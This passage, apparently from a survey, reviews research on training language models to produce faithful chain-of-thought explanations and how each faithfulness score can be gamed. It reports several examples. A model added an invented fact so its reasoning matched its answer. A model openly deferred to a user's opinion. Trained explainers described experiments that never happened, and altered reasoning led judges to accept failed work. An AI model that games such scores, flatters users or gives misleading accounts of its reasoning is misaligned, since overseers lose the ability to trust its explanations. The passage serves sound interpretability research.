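Training toward one of Lanham's four tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Random changes would have improved about 36 of 72 on each dataset, and if the tests all measured the same thing, training toward one should improve the other three. The planted-mistake and paraphrasing tests seem to conflict, since training toward the first made the score on the second worse in 8 of 12 cases. The planted-mistake test rewards a model for changing its answer when someone alters the reasoning,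 while the paraphrasing test rewards it for keeping its answer when only the wording changes. A model that becomes more sensitive to every edit will therefore do better on the planted-mistake test and worse on the paraphrasing test.

Training toward the unlearning test improved other scores more consistently, in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Part of this advantage comes from which cases were counted. The totals include CC-SHAP, a further test that improved every time, and leave out one LogiQA run in which the scores on all four of Lanham's tests got worse. If only Lanham's tests are counted and that run is included, scores improved in 18 of 24 cases (75%) on each dataset, compared with 63% and 71% for training toward one of Lanham's own tests. The gains were also small, with preference training raising scores by an average of 0.02 on scales with a maximum of 1.

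Sun and colleagues then read the chains of thought whose scores had risen most, from 27 questions. In 15 of these, scores had risen sharply on more than one test, usually because the reasoning now agreed with the answer. One of these questions asked which wheel would stop a car quicker. Before training, the reasoning favoured dry brake pads, but the model chose wet ones. After training, it still chose wet pads, but its reasoning now included the false claim that water "acts as a bonding agent" and increases friction. Its score on the cutting test rose from 0.19 to 0.92. Reasoning can score well on this test if it leads to the model's answer, even when it relies on an invented fact.

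Eight of the chains improved only on the planted-mistake test. Their average length fell from 899 to 730 characters, and all the answers were still correct. A necessity score should encourage models to remove idle text. However, a second method that confirms the first is also redundant by this measure, as in the 17 × 24 example, so a model under stronger pressure might learn to stop checking its work.

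Two chains improved only on the cutting test. One answered a question about how we can see that fur colour is inherited. The original reasoning stated early that parents pass the colour down, while the new version went through the options before choosing one. The chain's score rose from 0.00 to 0.96. Sun and colleagues interpret this as less post-hoc reasoning, but it could be that only the order changed. A model that states the deciding fact last will do well on this test even if its answer was fixed from the start.

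FaithMATE puts only mild pressure on the tests, because the model learns from chains it could already write. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries new text and repeats whatever earns a reward, would probably find more ways to game the tests. Sun and colleagues ruled it out because most of the tests take too long. The cutting test takes about 0.04 seconds per question, but the unlearning test takes 20 minutes.

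### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

A developer can also raise necessity scores by limiting what the model has access to when it answers. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on examples in which the answer follows from the written reasoning even if the question is misleading or missing. When the model then answers a multiple-choice question, a mask blocks its access to the question but not to its reasoning or the answer options.

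To test whether the benefits transferred, models were trained on one set of questions and tested on another. The overall score, from 0 to 1, combined four measures of how much the answer depends on the reasoning. Over six such tests, untrained models averaged 0.366 and models trained with CASE averaged 0.650. Three earlier training methods averaged 0.310, 0.328 and 0.365, so on average their gains didn't transfer.

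Much of CASE's advantage comes from the mask. On a set of easy science questions, replacing the reasoning with dots changed 4% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers before training and 8% after training without the mask. It changed 61% with the mask alone and 64% with both. A model that can't see the question has little information to answer from once the reasoning is removed too. Because the mask makes the reasoning necessary by design, it is not surprising that the result transfers to new questions.

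But reasoning can be necessary to an answer without explaining it. If the bank's model wrote only "The decision is to refuse" and then refused, its answer could depend entirely on that sentence. Wang, Yao and colleagues warn that a model forced from the start to answer from its reasoning alone may write text that just reveals the answer. They also point out that the mask doesn't remove information the model has already taken from the question while writing. The applicant's postcode could therefore still influence the decision through the model's internal states without appearing in the text.

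*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to answer questions about images. Rewarding correct answers alone often made the reasoning less faithful, so the researchers gave credit only when the answer was correct and the reasoning supported it. But some training examples included a correct caption or a correct piece of reasoning, and the models earned the full reward by following these, without learning to tell valid reasoning from invalid.

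### Rewarding reasoning that helps predict the model

An explanation that only reveals the answer to one question does little to help an observer predict the answer to another. Hase and Potts (2026) therefore trained models to write reasoning that makes such predictions possible, in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. In their main setting, the model answers a question that contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and then answers it again without the cue. Another model reads the reasoning from the first attempt and predicts the second answer. If the prediction is wrong, the model under training rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the prediction is right. Training then makes the successful version more likely and the original less likely.

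Hase and Potts measure the result with

score = √(share of influential cues detected × share of harmless cues correctly dismissed)

A model whose explanations always cited the cue as an influence would score zero, because it would never correctly identify a cue that had no effect. On questions about logical entailment, training raised the share of influential cues detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Assuming a 3% false alarm rate both before and after training, the score rises from √(0.12 × 0.97), or 0.34, to √(0.87 × 0.97), or 0.92. Hase and Potts report an overall improvement of 35 points.

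In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving for breakfast, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model agreed with the user, and its reasoning mentioned this opinion but not its effect on the answer. After training, the model reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally say yes, but then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The model was just as deferential as before, but a reader could now predict what it would have said without the opinion.

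The training worked much less well for cues that argue against an answer, such as a code comment marking an option as incorrect. The score for these rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. The two kinds of cue changed the model's answers about equally often. Hase and Potts suggest the gap arises because language models handle negation badly. A model with a general ability to report what influenced it should still have done better, so the training probably taught something narrower.

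They also trained models on more general questions without planted cues. For each original question, a language model wrote a related one, for instance by changing "most" to "least". Prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four main question sets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to guess rather than from its reasoning. More predictable answers can be good. If the bank's model became predictable by actually applying the 43% rule, applicants would be better off and the debt explanation would become true. But a developer who looked only at prediction accuracy would wrongly conclude that the model had become better at explaining itself. Hase and Potts avoid this mistake by also measuring how accurate the predictor is without the reasoning.

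### Reports of experiments that never happened

Karvonen and colleagues tried to train models to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour. They used reports from CHIVE, the system in which Claude edits prompts to find out what causes a behaviour, as training examples. Each report listed the causes, the experiments supporting each one, and the hypotheses that the experiments refuted. The model's report on the animation script, for example, includes the finding that the model gets the range right about 97% of the time when the parameters have neutral names.

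The trained model writes its report about a new conversation without running experiments, so it can only guess at their results. Karvonen and colleagues found that the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. They gave the explanations to five other models, which predicted how edits to the prompt would change the behaviour. The explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse, because the strongest could already predict well from the conversation alone and the false details misled them.

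The trained models also attributed their answers to cues too readily. When Qwen3-8B explained its verdict on a moral conflict, it attributed the verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 82% of those where it hadn't. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B did better, at 61% and 31%. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training, always attributed the models' answers to the opinion when asked to explain them.

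Qwen3-8B gave far fewer false alarms on these conflicts after yes-or-no training on the same kind of experiments. The two tasks are not strictly comparable, because assessing one suggested cause is easier than finding the cause in a long conversation. Another difference is that each yes-or-no label came from a measured change in behaviour, while the reports also contained Claude's interpretation, which might be partly wrong. A model can imitate the style of a report without learning which cause to name.

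Karvonen and colleagues also had trouble grading the open-ended explanations. Untrained models often wrote longer explanations with more guesses, which can inflate any score that counts how many true causes an explanation mentions. On cases with a single clear trigger, the trained models named it more often. The researchers treat this result as preliminary because the same system produced both the training data and the test.

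### How each criterion fails

Each of the stricter criteria has a characteristic way of failing, but researchers have observed only some of these failures.

| Score | How it could rise without a better explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | The model invents details | Observed after training on detailed reports; only argued for training on a specificity score |
| Necessity of highlighted words | The model treats fragments differently from complete texts | Demonstrated with a purpose-built program |
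| Necessity of written reasoning | The answer depends on text that doesn't state the real reason | Greater dependence observed; a reason hidden by the training only argued |
| Falsifiability | The model makes only safe or trivial predictions | Only argued |
| Prediction accuracy | The model's answers become easier to guess | Observed on two of four question sets |

A plausibility score is no better as a training target. The JUPE experiments showed that a supportive explanation makes most AI judges more lenient, and *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that altering the reasoning text can make judges accept failed work more often.

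There is strong reason to expect that training on a specificity score would produce invented details, even without a direct experiment. A rubric applied only to the text gives the bank's false explanation about debt the same marks as the true one about the postcode. Training on that rubric would discourage the vague sentence about an overall risk profile, but it would not favor the true explanation over the false one.

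The bank's model could make a safe prediction, such as "The same applicant would also have been refused with debt payments at 46% of income." An engineer could refute this with one trial, so it is falsifiable, but almost anyone would have guessed it. If the score is the share of predictions that come true, the model's best strategy is to make as many of these as it can and never mention the postcode.

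### Rewarding risk and punishing error

A score can discourage trivial predictions by measuring how much an explanation changes what an observer expects. One standard way to do this is

gain = log₂(probability after reading) − log₂(probability before reading)

where both probabilities are the observer's, for the outcome that actually occurs. Suppose an observer is 95% sure of a refusal at 46% and becomes 99% sure after reading the explanation. If the model refuses, the gain is only 0.06 bits. Now suppose the explanation says that a new postcode would bring approval, and this raises the observer's estimate of approval from 10% to 90%. The gain is 3.17 bits if the model approves and −3.17 bits if it refuses. A bold explanation therefore earns much more than a trivial one, but only if it is right.

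Penalties seem to help. The score from Hase and Potts falls when an explanation attributes the answer to a cue that had no influence, as well as when it omits one that did. Their method raised the score by 27 points, compared with 5 for an earlier method that rewrote only the reasoning that had failed to mention an influential cue. The penalties may not explain the whole difference. If a penalty were too harsh, a model unsure of its reasons would do best to write something vague.

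All of this depends on measuring what the model does. Measured outcomes are the best protection against invented details, since a detail that leads to wrong predictions loses points however precise it is. The measurements can go out of date, though, because training on explanations may also change the behaviour being explained. Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty during yes-or-no training that kept the model's ordinary behaviour almost the same, but the model's predictions did not improve.

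### Hidden questions and multiple tests

A developer can also keep the test questions hidden and vary them. Hase and Potts trained on six cues and tested on six others, using two training methods with the same reward. The score on the unseen cues reached 81% with rewritten reasoning, but levelled off at about 67% with reinforcement learning alone. With reinforcement learning alone, the model's reasoning also grew from 137 words to 187.

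However, the hidden cues still favoured an answer, so a developer who tested only on them would have missed the weak results for cues against an answer. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between training on cues and training on general questions. Hidden questions therefore need to differ in kind from those used in training, as they did when Karvonen and colleagues trained models on varied conversations and tested them on planted hints.

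Schuff and colleagues suggest that using several scores at once might have slowed the decline they saw on HotpotQA. Sun and colleagues tried something similar by merging models, adding together the changes that training had made to each one. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA. Higher scores are better, except for paraphrasing, where the best score is zero.

| Model | Cut short | Planted mistake | Dots | Paraphrase |
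|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| Trained toward the cutting test | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Trained toward the dots test | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| The two trained models merged | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 | −0.04 |

Merging raised three scores far above those of either trained model, but it made the paraphrasing score worse than the untrained model's. The merged model apparently became more sensitive to any change, even rewording that shouldn't matter. Without the paraphrasing test, merging would have looked like a pure improvement. Adding tests protects against gaming only if no single trick can satisfy them all. CASE shows the same weakness in a combined score, since its mask raises the results for both cutting and dots.

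### Keeping a score out of training

The most cautious option is not to train on the score, so that it remains an independent check. *Position* (2026), subtitled "It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency", argues instead that tests of whether a model's reasoning matches its behaviour on altered questions can also serve as training objectives. Hase and Potts's results give this some support, because their training made models' explanations mention the influence of cues much more often.

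Training that ignores faithfulness can also produce unfaithful reasoning. In the experiments with image questions, rewarding only correct answers often made the reasoning less faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can raise a model's reward while its reasoning continues to under-report the shortcuts it takes. The paper changes the structure of training so that more of the shortcut's influence passes through the written reasoning, without adding a faithfulness score to the reward. The scores can then still be used to check the result, although CASE shows that a structural change can also raise some scores almost by design.

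A developer could, for example, train on measured predictions and reserve the unlearning test for audits, where 20 minutes per question is less of a problem. The developer would still need to avoid using the audit score to choose between models, because training fifty versions and releasing the one with the best audit score is a slow way of training on the audit.
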